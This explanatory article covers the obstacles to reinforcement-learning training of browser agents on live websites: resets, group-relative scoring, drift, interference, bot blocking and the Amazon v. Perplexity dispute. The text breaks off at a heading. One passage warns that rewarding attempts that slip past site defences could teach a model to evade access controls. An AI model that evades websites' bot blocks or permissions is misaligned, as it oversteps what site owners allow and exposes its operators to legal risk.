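# Why live websites and company software cannot be reset for AI training, and how far copies can replace them

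## How computer-use agents learn from repeated attempts

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates websites and software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Developers want these agents to do ordinary work in a browser or an office program, such as booking travel, paying bills and moving records from one system to another. A model that can describe how to do these tasks often fails when it has to do them, and practice is a large part of the remedy. In this practice, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that went well. An attempt is one complete run from start to finish, also called a rollout, trajectory or episode. Reinforcement learning works best when the trainer can run the same task repeatedly from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange for a maths problem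 but often impossible on a live website.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose an agent has to book a room in Lisbon for two adults from 12 to 15 March. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way of connecting a model to a browser. At each step the agent receives a screenshot of the page, the page's address, a list of open tabs and a short text message about what its last action changed. It writes some reasoning and then picks one or more of 13 actions. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking, dragging, typing and scrolling. Another, "done", ends the attempt and gives the user an answer. The browser carries out the chosen actions, and the agent receives a screenshot of the changed page.

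To book a stay in Lisbon, the agent enters the destination, picks the dates on a calendar, sets the number of guests, searches, opens a listing, fills in the details and confirms. This takes perhaps twenty steps, and some of them can go wrong without any visible sign. In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project that built practice websites for agents, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues describe two ways an agent can fail. It may search and filter correctly, then stall at an unfamiliar calendar. Or it may fail to work the guest-count control and leave the default number in place, which produces no error message and can lead to a confirmation page for the wrong number of people. Whether the task succeeded depends on the record stored on the server, and the screenshot shows only part of that record.

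### Why copying successes is not enough

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. The trainer collects recordings of people, or of a stronger model, completing tasks, and trains the agent to take the same action in the same situation. This works well for short tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), agents trained this way struggle on long tasks because errors compound and the agent has to recover from them.

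*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that once a learner makes a mistake, it may face situations that the expert it was imitating never encountered. It then has no example to copy, so another mistake becomes more likely. Even if the chance of a mistake stayed constant, an agent that takes the right action 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes would finish a 30-step task only about 55% of the time.

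If a demonstrator always picks the right dates, the training data has no examples of what to do after opening the wrong month. Pandya and colleagues argue that keeping the demonstrator's failures in the data would help less than one might hope, because a large model demonstrating a task makes different mistakes from the small model learning it. A small model will click a dead button six times in a row, for example, and needs to learn to stop, but a large model rarely makes this mistake.

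In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recover from mistakes in long desktop tasks. They replayed failed attempts up to a point after the decisive mistake, then handed control back to the agent. One mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recovered in 2 of the 571 situations it was given (0.35%). Further training on clean successes raised its success rate on new tasks from 9.2% to 13.8% but left its recovery rate at 0.35%. Training on 8,577 recorded recoveries instead raised its recovery rate to 10.3% and its success rate on new tasks to 24.5%.

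That second kind of training was still imitation, so imitation can teach agents to recover from mistakes if the examples start from the kinds of situations their mistakes create. To produce those examples, Hu and colleagues had to rebuild each broken situation exactly by replaying actions on machines they controlled. This alternative to reinforcement learning therefore also requires an environment that can be returned to a particular state.

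Agents also appear able to recover more often than they do. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seldom return to an earlier, undamaged state on their own. When the researchers explicitly told a model to restore a particular earlier state, its recovery rate rose more than tenfold.

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action. The model attempts a task, something scores the result, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model encounters its own mistakes, and an attempt that recovers from one earns full marks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a small model before and after such training on a grid puzzle and a programming task. From the same ordinary situation, the trained model chose the better action in 42.8% of cases in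 the puzzle and 46.8% in programming. After the researchers inserted a wrong move, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Neither task involves a website, so the evidence for computer use is indirect, but the results are what one would expect if practice mainly teaches recovery from mistakes, which clean demonstrations leave out.

### The arithmetic of a group

Training uses the score from each attempt to adjust the model, but success at an easy task deserves less credit than success at a hard one. One older approach trains a second network to predict how well the model should do, and rewards the model for beating that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of those attempts replaces the second network's prediction.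 Methods of this kind are called group-relative training.

In the Lisbon booking example, the model makes eight attempts from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model picks its actions partly at random. A checker gives 1 to each success and 0 to each failure, and in this example two attempts succeed.

1. The average score is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
2. Each success scores 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 relative to the group.
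3. Each failure scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
4. Training raises the probability of the actions in the two successes and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers.

In the system that Yang and colleagues built, every step of an attempt receives that attempt's score, so a pointless detour on the way to a successful booking gets the same credit as choosing the right dates. Repetition helps because detours also occur in failed attempts. Over many groups of attempts, their credit tends to cancel out, while the steps that separate success from failure continue to accumulate it. To assign credit more precisely, Pandya and colleagues add a separate score for each step, which a second AI model produces from the screenshots.

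GRPO in its original form has one more operation. It divides each relative score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores differ from one another. When scores are only 0 or 1, this equals the square root of p × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. For two successes in eight it is 0.433, and the scores become +1.73 and −0.58. The effect shows up when groups of different difficulty stand side by side:

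| Successes out of 8 | Success / failure score, no division | Success / failure score, with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the influence of lopsided groups, in which most attempts succeed or most fail. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with division and to its square without it. Other things being equal, a group with one success in eight attempts therefore moves the model about 66% as far as an evenly split group with division, and 44% as far without it.

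Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight is desirable. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard it as a bias towards tasks that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, and they drop the division. By contrast, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that final accuracy on maths problems was 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher when each problem had its own divisor than when all problems shared one. Among computer-use researchers, Yang and colleagues use the division, while Pandya and colleagues omit it.

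The top and bottom rows of the table matter more here than the choice of divisor. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each attempt's score equals the average, so every relative score is 0. There is then no difference between attempts to learn from, and the compute used for them is wasted. The chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the model's chance of success on a single attempt. It affects about one group in ten when p is 25% and about two in three when p is 5%.

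Such cases are common in real task collections. Bay and Yearick used one model's measured success rates on 215,608 maths problems and found that groups of eight attempts would give no signal on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 would give none on 17%.

Trainers therefore try to find tasks of medium difficulty. Pandya and colleagues let the model try every candidate task four times and kept those it solved one to three times. Yang and colleagues discarded groups of attempts as they appeared if all the attempts succeeded or all failed. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* suggests focusing on tasks the model solves roughly 30 to 70% of the time, and updating the selection as the model improves.

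This is also why training usually starts with imitation. A model that never completes a booking has only failed attempts to learn from, and a few demonstrations are enough to get it started. Yang and colleagues used 412 demonstrations to raise a small model's average success on three live-web benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.4%. On the hard tasks of one benchmark, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points when the model had first trained on demonstrations, but only 2.3 points when it had not.

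Training this way takes many attempts. In the Microsoft run, each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 128 attempts. The published result came after 50 updates, or 6,400 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 50 turns, so the run needed up to 320,000 browser turns to train a fairly small model on five practice applications. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts.

### Why mathematics and coding came easily

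Group-relative training was developed on mathematics, which suits it almost perfectly. A maths problem is a piece of text, so the trainer can pose exactly the same problem any number of times, and one attempt cannot affect another. Extra attempts require only more computing, and DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers to each question. A program can then compare each final answer with the known one, so scoring is quick and leaves little room for dispute. The lab can do all this without outsiders' permission or knowledge. Liu and colleagues ran their whole training recipe in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

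Coding is a little harder, because a programming agent edits files, installs packages and sometimes deletes something it needed. Trainers usually run the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system and programs, which they can discard and recreate from a stored image. Tests then check whether the code works. Trainers can also return to the middle of an attempt. *ReTerm* (2026), a method for training agents that work at the command line, restores the situations in which a model failed and has a stronger model continue from there. A container allows a full reset only if it holds everything the task touches. If the task sends requests to another company's service, the trainer can't reset that service.

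Group-relative training depends on comparing attempts at the same task, which is difficult when the task runs on someone else's server. In the Lisbon booking example, the calendar, prices and list of free rooms are in the booking company's database. If the first attempt succeeds, the room is gone and the second attempt faces a different task. If the third fails, the agent may have misclicked, or another customer may have booked first, and the relative scores don't distinguish between these causes. The trainer also can't check the result in the database, and somebody has to pay for the room. Restarting the browser solves none of these problems, and Bang and colleagues note that resetting a production website is often infeasible.

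## What a reset is, and how exact it has to be

A reset returns a task to a known starting state, which includes everything that determines what happens next. For a hotel booking, that means the open page and cookies in the browser, but also the booking company's list of free rooms, its prices, the customer's account history and today's date. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering training runs after a crash, sorts an agent's surroundings into files, running programs and external systems. It saves and restores the files and programs but not the external systems, and it runs agents in a sealed environment so that they cannot change those systems.

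Even a small simulated world holds state that is easy to overlook. To return a simulated robot to an earlier moment, the training method in *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) saves the positions and speeds of its joints, the simulation clock, several counters and the internal state of the random-number generator. Without the generator's state, the restored simulation would look the same but then draw different random numbers.

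How much a trainer must restore depends on what the task can change. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compares three ways of sending a programming agent back to an earlier point: saving text notes, the source code, or the whole machine. If all the progress is in the source code, restoring the code is enough. If the task also changes a database, an installed package or a running service, restoring only the notes or code can lose something that a snapshot of the whole machine would keep.

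An exact reset makes the environment repeatable, but the agent can still act differently on each run. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses practice websites that respond identically whenever an agent repeats the same actions. The model's choices still vary between runs, which group-relative training requires.

### Things that look like a reset

Opening a clean browser removes the old pages, cookies and half-typed form entries, but a booking already made stays in the company's database. Pressing undo reverses one change inside one program, but it doesn't withdraw the notification already sent to a colleague about that change.

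Cancelling a hotel booking adds a second event to the first. The room may become free again, but the account now shows a cancelled booking, the hotel has received two messages and the customer may owe a fee. Opening a new account hides the agent's history, but the room the agent booked under the old account is still taken. The new account also provides a different starting point, with no saved card or past stays and perhaps a new-customer discount.

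Trainers sometimes settle for a partial reset to save time. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a project that trains agents on phones, reports that reinstalling a phone's system takes several minutes. So between attempts the phone only returns to its home screen, and changes to files or the clipboard can carry over into the next attempt. Even a reinstall would not remove social media posts, because they are not stored on the phone.

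Replaying recorded responses comes closer. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use online services through programming interfaces instead of a screen. It recorded what the live services returned during a successful run, then replayed those responses to every agent. Conditions were identical for all agents as long as their requests were similar to the recorded ones. Any other request produced an error, so an agent that found a new route to the goal would fail. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in older tests that use saved web pages, where an agent can follow only the recorded path.

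### Four test cases

**A desktop program in a virtual machine** is easy to reset, because a virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its memory and disk can be copied like any other data. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) uses such copies to try several next actions at once. Each action runs in its own machine, restored to the same moment, and the machines share nothing that an action could change. A trainer doesn't always need to copy the whole machine. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) keeps each attempt's changeable data in a private "state capsule" and reuses the programs that are already running.

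A snapshot covers only the machine, not the outside services it uses. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a way to save a running browser, including the memory of the scripts on its pages. Restoring it closes the existing network connections, so each restored browser must open new ones. The paper's tests compare the screen and the task score before and after the restore, but according to the paper, this does not guarantee that the browser will behave identically from then on when outside services are involved.

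Suppose the virtual machine contains a browser open on an airline's website. Restoring the snapshot brings back yesterday's page with yesterday's price, but the next click fetches today's price from the airline. Even if the agent only looked at flights and left nothing to undo, its second attempt is a different task. To reset the task, the trainer therefore has to undo the agent's changes and also control those that other people and the passage of time would cause.

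**A personalised shop page.** *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shop's homepage may display different products at each visit, so the same sequence of clicks can end differently. The variation may depend partly on what the shop has stored about the visitor and partly on location, time of day or a random draw. An outsider cannot list or restore all the relevant state.

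Whether a trainer can reset an action depends more on who controls all the records it changes than on the kind of action. Deleting a sent email, for example, removes it from the sender's "sent" folder but not from the recipient's inbox, and the recipient may already have replied. In a copy of an email service, both mailboxes can sit in one database, so restoring that database to its earlier state removes the message from both. For this reason, Pandya and colleagues define the state of their practice websites as the contents of the database.

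### Five requirements for a training environment

Pandya and colleagues list five things that reinforcement learning needs from an environment, and compare the live web with their own copies on each:

| Requirement | Live website | Copy that the trainer owns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reset | None; listings, dates and layouts move between attempts | Restore a saved database for each task |
| Volume of attempts | Sites slow down or block automated visitors | Run many instances side by side |
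| Trustworthy reward | A second model infers the outcome from screenshots | Compare the outcome with a reference taken from the database |
| Stationarity | Pages and listings change during training | Data stay fixed, so a task keeps its meaning |
| Safety of destructive actions | Changes affect real accounts, irreversibly | Discard the damaged copy |

Exact reset and stationarity overlap, but they concern different stretches of time. A reset makes two attempts start from the same state, even if they run a minute apart. Stationarity means that what a task requires stays the same from the first week of training to the last. A page in an online encyclopedia might be nearly stationary for months, although no outsider can reset it.

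Even with a perfect reset, training can go wrong if the reward is inaccurate. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) considers a checker that wrongly fails one in ten successful attempts at random. In 57% of groups where all eight attempts succeeded, the checker would fail at least one, and training would penalise a correct attempt.

Pandya and colleagues treat all five requirements as preconditions for training, and rule out the live web because it does not meet them all. They build copies, so the comparison naturally favours copies. At least one of the five requirements also looks too strict. Yang and colleagues gave each attempt its own browser but could not restore the live sites, and their agent still improved substantially. An exact reset therefore cannot be necessary for every kind of task, and the mathematics of group-relative training helps to explain why.

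### Unequal starts add noise

Textbook reinforcement learning allows attempts to start in different states. *K-Myriad* (2026) describes the usual assumption for parallel training, which is that many identical, independent copies of an environment each draw a starting state at random from the same probability distribution.

The hotel booking example can show how much harm this does. Suppose half the attempts start when plenty of rooms are free, and the agent succeeds in 80% of them. The other half start when few rooms remain, and it succeeds in 20%. Each success scores 1 and each failure scores 0.

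1. The overall success rate is 50%, so the variance of the score, a measure of how much it spreads, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Each starting point's success rate lies 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the starting point contributes 0.3² = 0.09.
3. The remaining 0.16 arises after the start, from the agent's choices and how they play out.
4. The share due to the starting point is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 36%.

Sakib calls this fraction the "luck share". Because of this luck, a single comparison can be badly misleading. If one attempt has an easy start and another has a hard start, the probability that only the easy one succeeds is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that only the hard one succeeds is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So when exactly one succeeds, it is the one with the easy start 94% of the time.

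Over many attempts, though, the luck cancels out. Suppose the agent chooses at random between two methods, and method A is slightly better from either start:

| | Easy start | Hard start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Method B | 75% | 15% | 45% |

Sometimes method B succeeds only because it gets the easy start. But if the starts are assigned at random, method A gets the easy start just as often, so with enough attempts the measured difference settles at the true 10 points. Random starts add noise, which makes the measurement less precise, but they don't add bias, which would make it wrong on average.

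A lucky start can raise an attempt's score, but it does not bias the update on average. Training multiplies each attempt's relative score by a direction of change that would make the attempt's actions more likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely, and these directions average to zero over the agent's own random choices. The bonus from a lucky start is the same whatever the agent does, so multiplying it by these directions also gives an average of zero. Sakib proves that the expected update points the right way whether the attempts in a group share their outside conditions or draw them separately. The update is slightly too small because each attempt's score is included in the group average. With eight attempts, it is seven eighths of its proper size.

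This proof covers training that only subtracts the group average. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, the divisor depends on chance across the whole group, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. In Sakib's small worked example, sharing the conditions rather than separating them changed the expected update only in the third decimal place.

Even without bias, noise can increase the number of comparisons between attempts that a trainer needs. With a luck share of 36%, it takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many comparisons to get an average as precise as identical starts would give. With a luck share of 80%, it takes five times as many. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained to send incoming jobs to one of two servers. The best rule is to pick the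 shorter queue, but ordinary training struggled to learn it because a burst of large jobs could make a good choice look bad. When the researchers judged each choice against what was normal for the jobs that arrived, the variance of the updates fell 50-fold and the final score rose by 33%. Their method learned what was normal by running the same sequence of jobs repeatedly, which a live website does not allow.

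Sakib tested matched conditions on a small language model working in a simulated back office, where it updated addresses, issued refunds and scheduled shipments. A quarter of its eligible tool calls hit a fault, such as an error or out-of-date information. In one version of the training, all attempts in a group faced the same schedule of faults, while in the other each attempt had its own. Sharing the schedule raised final success by 5.1 percentage points on average, and it helped in every repetition. But it missed the target for faster learning that Sakib had registered in advance, and the difference was close to zero when the noise came from random grading errors. The results give modest support for matching conditions, and they come from only three repetitions.

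Identical starts also have a drawback. In the hotel example, if all eight attempts share a start, about 17% of groups will be all successes or all failures, and the model learns nothing from those groups. If each attempt draws its own start, fewer than 1% of groups will be like this. That doesn't make random starts better, because in many of the extra mixed groups the outcomes differ only through luck. But it does mean that reducing noise in the comparisons doesn't guarantee less noise in the updates. Sakib constructs a case in which sharing conditions reduces the variance of the comparisons by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the updates.

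Some training methods need an exact reset. To find out which of two clicks is better on a half-completed form, a trainer has to start both attempts with the form in the same state. A virtual machine can restore that state directly. On a live site, the trainer would have to repeat every earlier step and hope that the site responded as before.

### Attempts that interfere add bias

The reassuring result depends on each attempt's luck being independent of what the other attempts do. On a shared website, it often isn't.

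Suppose one room is left and two attempts to book it run at the same time. One uses a careful method that would succeed 90% of the time on its own. The other uses a hasty method that would succeed only 60% of the time on its own but always finishes first. If the hasty attempt fails, the room stays free.

The hasty attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The careful one can succeed only when the hasty one has failed, so its success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Training will therefore favour the hasty method by 24 points, although the careful method is better by 30 points for a customer booking alone. Running more pairs would only make the trainer more confident in the wrong answer. The cancelling argument fails here because the hasty attempt lowers the careful one's score, which raises its own score relative to the group.

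Limits on traffic can have the same effect. If several attempts share an account and one makes so many requests that the site slows the account down, the others may fail as a result. When Kamiński and colleagues checked whether recorded tasks still worked, they lost nine of ten Wikipedia runs to rate limits triggered by their own traffic. They then assigned each service to a single worker, so that no service received two of their requests at once. This solves the problem of simultaneous traffic, but it would not undo a room booking made by an earlier attempt.

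An attempt can also make later ones too easy. If an agent has to switch on a phone setting and nobody switches it off afterward, the next attempt starts with the task already done, and an agent that does nothing gets full marks. *Darwin Mobile Agent* treats leftover changes as useful practice for the messiness of real phones, but adds periodic full resets because a fixed set of tasks could otherwise become trivial.

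Economists know this problem from experiments on online marketplaces. If a platform raises its fee on half the listings, some guests will book from the other half instead, so the difference in bookings between the halves will overstate the effect of raising the fee on every listing. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) estimates that such interference accounted for at least 32.6% of the measured effect in a test on Airbnb, although not all of its results were statistically significant. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference among bidders made the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Both figures come from markets with human participants, so they are a poor guide to the size of the bias in agent training, but they show that interference bias is not always small.

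For ordinary group-relative training, then, keeping attempts separate matters more than making their starts identical. *AMBER* (2026) trains agents on WebArena, a set of practice websites that researchers can host themselves. Some WebArena tasks change stored records, which separate browsers would still share, so *AMBER* gives each simultaneous attempt its own copy of the website. On a live site, spreading out visits can come close to this separation for tasks that only read information, but attempts that book, buy or post all draw on the same records and can affect one another.

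### How quickly websites drift

Drift is change over time in a site's pages, data or rules that alters what a task means or whether anyone can do it. Researchers rarely measure drift directly, partly because, as *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, important changes to websites happen over long periods and measuring them would take repeated experiments.

Old test sets offer a rough substitute. WebVoyager, released in January 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In November 2026, *WebHarbor*, a project that builds copies of websites, reported that changes to the sites had made 22% of those tasks outdated. Xue and colleagues found faster decay in Mind2Web, a larger collection from 2023. Of the 650 Mind2Web tasks they checked for a study published in April 2025, 47% were either invalid or had an outdated reference path. The two figures measure different things, since a task can remain possible after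 its recorded path stops working.

The number of tasks judged impossible or outdated also depends on the evaluator. *Back to Basics* (2026) excluded 48 WebVoyager tasks as impossible and another 16 because their wording was out of date, 10% in total. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), the company Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, rewrote tasks and made some of them easier. For example, it changed a search for a recipe with a five-star rating to one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars.

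These rates are a serious problem for a test used for years, but less so for a short training run. If tasks expired at a steady pace, even the Mind2Web rate would remove only about 1% of them in two weeks. Actual losses are likely to be more uneven, because a redesign can break every task on a site overnight, and a task to book a room in March stops working in April.

Content changes much faster than tasks expire. Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded requests to 113 live services and got the same result only 33% of the time. Another 67% of the requests still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because the service had changed. These shares exclude 320 failures with no clear cause. Developer tools gave identical results 90% of the time, but science and health services only 19%. Nearly half the requests went to legal and compliance services, so the overall figure may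 not hold for the web as a whole.

Much of this change is harmless in group-relative training. Attempts at the same task usually run close together in time, so the site is roughly the same for all of them. If it breaks for the whole group, every attempt fails, which wastes computing time but doesn't teach the model anything false.

An outdated stored answer is more dangerous. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents on live sites, found that 13 of 100 public tasks had reference answers that no longer matched the site or used a different definition from the site's. A trainer who scored attempts against such an answer would give an agent full marks for recalling the old figure from its training data and none for reading the current figure off the page.

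## Bot detection, rate limits and permission to use a site

Unequal starts and outdated answers matter only if an agent can reach the page. Many live websites block it with an error message or a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

An agent can face three kinds of barrier on a website. The first is a technical block, when the site refuses the connection or shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The second is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests the agent can make in a given time. The third is a lack of permission, when the site's terms of service or the law forbid a visit even though every page would load.

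A site can detect bots, limit request rates or refuse permission without doing the other two. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, for example, concerns an agent that was able to load Amazon's pages. Many sites also refuse permission informally, through a file called robots.txt that asks particular automated visitors to stay away. Modern Retail reported in November 2025 that Amazon had added two more OpenAI programs to its file, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. These requests are not legally binding, and a program can ignore them (EMARKETER, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*).

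A rate limit slows training but doesn't necessarily make it impossible. It is less of a problem than a technical block, which a trainer can't get past by waiting. Suppose a site allows a trainer 60 page loads a minute, and each attempt needs 30. The 6,400 attempts in the Microsoft training run would need 192,000 page loads, which would take 53 hours on that site.

### How sites recognise automation, and why they try

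The simplest signal is the user-agent string, a line of text that the browser sends with each request and that names the browser. Sites also check where a request comes from, because most customers connect from homes, offices and phones, while trainers usually run their browsers in data centres. Other signals include the speed and regularity of the clicks, the number of pages requested and the technical characteristics of the browser. Security software typically combines these signals into a score, and the site's operator sets the score that triggers a puzzle or a refusal. No signal is conclusive, so sites sometimes turn away real people.

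Group-relative training can easily look like abuse. A site's owner might see eight visitors arrive from the same data centre at about the same time, look up the same hotel for the same dates, and return later to do it again. The owner cannot easily tell this from an attempt to hoard rooms.

Sites have good reasons to look for such patterns. Criminals use bots to test stolen passwords and card numbers, resellers use them to buy up tickets, and competitors use them to copy prices and listings. Even harmless bots take up server capacity that the owner pays for.

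Advertising gives shops a reason to refuse even an agent that behaves perfectly. Shops earn money by showing products to people as they browse, and an agent that shops for someone removes that audience. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the real motive behind Amazon's dispute with Perplexity might be the tens of billions of dollars Amazon could lose in advertising.

### How much blocking costs an agent

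In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, its comparison set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With that setup, even an agent that never made a mistake could have completed only about 62% of the tasks.

That percentage depends on how the agent connects. Pandya and colleagues tested the same models on live sites through a browser running in an ordinary data centre and through a hosted browser, a paid cloud service that sites block less often. They ran both tests with a 9-billion-parameter model that had only learned the format of browser actions, and again after the model had trained on 21,009 successful recordings from practice websites.

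| Test | Model | Data centre | Hosted browser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Before main training | 50.9% | 66.5% | 15.6 points |
| WebVoyager | After main training | 55.6% | 71.5% | 15.9 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | Before main training | 29.5% | 40.5% | 11.0 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | After main training | 37.2% | 43.4% | 6.2 points |

On WebVoyager, changing the browser raised the score about three times as much as training the model did. Anyone comparing two published agents therefore needs to know how each one connected, because a difference of 15 points may have nothing to do with the models. The smaller differences on Online-Mind2Web are less certain, because with 300 tasks a gap of 6 points could plausibly be chance.

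These scores also give a rough estimate of how many successes blocking prevents. Before its main training, the model scored 27% lower in the data centre than with a hosted browser on Online-Mind2Web, and 23% lower on WebVoyager. Both figures are below *WebHarbor*'s 38%, but they measure lost successes, and a small model would have failed some of the blocked tasks anyway. A hosted browser also may not get past every block, and the two teams used different setups. Together, the results suggest that blocking is a large problem for agents in data centres, but they don't establish a single rate for the whole web.

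### Why a block should not count as a failure

When a site blocks an agent, the failure is weak evidence about the agent's skill, but a simple scoring system gives the attempt a 0, the same score as a wrong booking. The harm depends on which attempts the site blocks.

If the site blocks every attempt at a task, all of those attempts are wasted. At the rate *WebHarbor* reports, this would happen to about six of the 16 tasks in each update of the Microsoft run, or about 48 of the 128 attempts.

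If the site blocks attempts at random, the blocks add noise but no bias, as unequal starts do. They also shrink the difference that training is trying to detect. Suppose method A succeeds 55% of the time and method B 45%, and the site blocks 38% of attempts regardless of method:

1. Method A's measured success rate falls to 0.62 × 55% = 34.1%.
2. Method B's falls to 0.62 × 45% = 27.9%.
3. The 10-point difference shrinks to 6.2 points.
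4. Detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence takes about 2.2 times as many attempts.

Blocking harms training most when it depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose a careful method, which opens many pages to compare rooms, succeeds 80% of the time when not blocked, but the site blocks 40% of its attempts. A hasty method, which opens few pages, succeeds 60% of the time when not blocked, and the site blocks only 10% of its attempts. If blocked attempts count as failures, the measured success rates are 0.6 × 80% = 48% for the careful method and 0.9 × 60% = 54% for the hasty one. Training would favour the hasty method even though the careful one is better when the site doesn't block the agent, and more attempts would not correct this.

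Pandya and colleagues describe a similar danger in their practice websites. If a feature is broken and training penalizes the agent for every resulting failure, the agent may learn to avoid that feature even on sites where it works. In one set of 37 tasks on their practice forum, the number solved rose from 0 to 36 after they repaired the interface and made the pages load faster.

One remedy is to discard blocked attempts instead of scoring them. In the example above, this would restore the correct comparison of 80% to 60%. However, the trainer first has to recognise every block. A CAPTCHA is obvious in a screenshot, but a site may also respond to suspected automation by slowing down or returning no search results, which looks like an ordinary failure. Discarding attempts also leaves the model with less practice on the sites that block it most.

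When a model trains on sites that restrict automation, an attempt that gets past a site's defences can earn full marks, while one that stops at them earns none. Over many attempts, this could teach the model to evade access controls even if its developer never intended it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over agents' access to websites concerns Comet, a Perplexity web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to SiliconANGLE, Perplexity had earlier agreed to stop using its agents on Amazon, but started again when it released Comet. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate openly and demanded that it stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued on 4 November.

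Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, a district judge issued a temporary ban on 9 March 2026, but an appeals court suspended it on 30 March while Perplexity appealed. The appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

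The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet's assistant shops there. The Comet browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court treated the assistant as a tool, because the law applies to people and companies. It also found that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers, so it was the user who accessed them.

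The court was also cautious because the hacking law carries criminal penalties, so judges resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. Under Amazon's interpretation, customers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest, such as Rijo's (2026) statement in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court, and left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would be entering the site. There had been no trial, so the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

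Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the continuing case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

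The ruling is little reassurance to a developer who wants to train on live sites. It helped Perplexity that a customer's own browser contacted Amazon. A typical training run has no customer, and the developer's own or rented machines contact the site directly, so the developer would find it much harder to argue that somebody else was accessing the site.

That doesn't make every training visit illegal. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same appeals court found that collecting data from public pages probably did not violate the hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of service. Logging in after an explicit refusal is riskier. In an earlier case that Smith discusses, the appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable because it kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

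### The arguments for and against letting agents in

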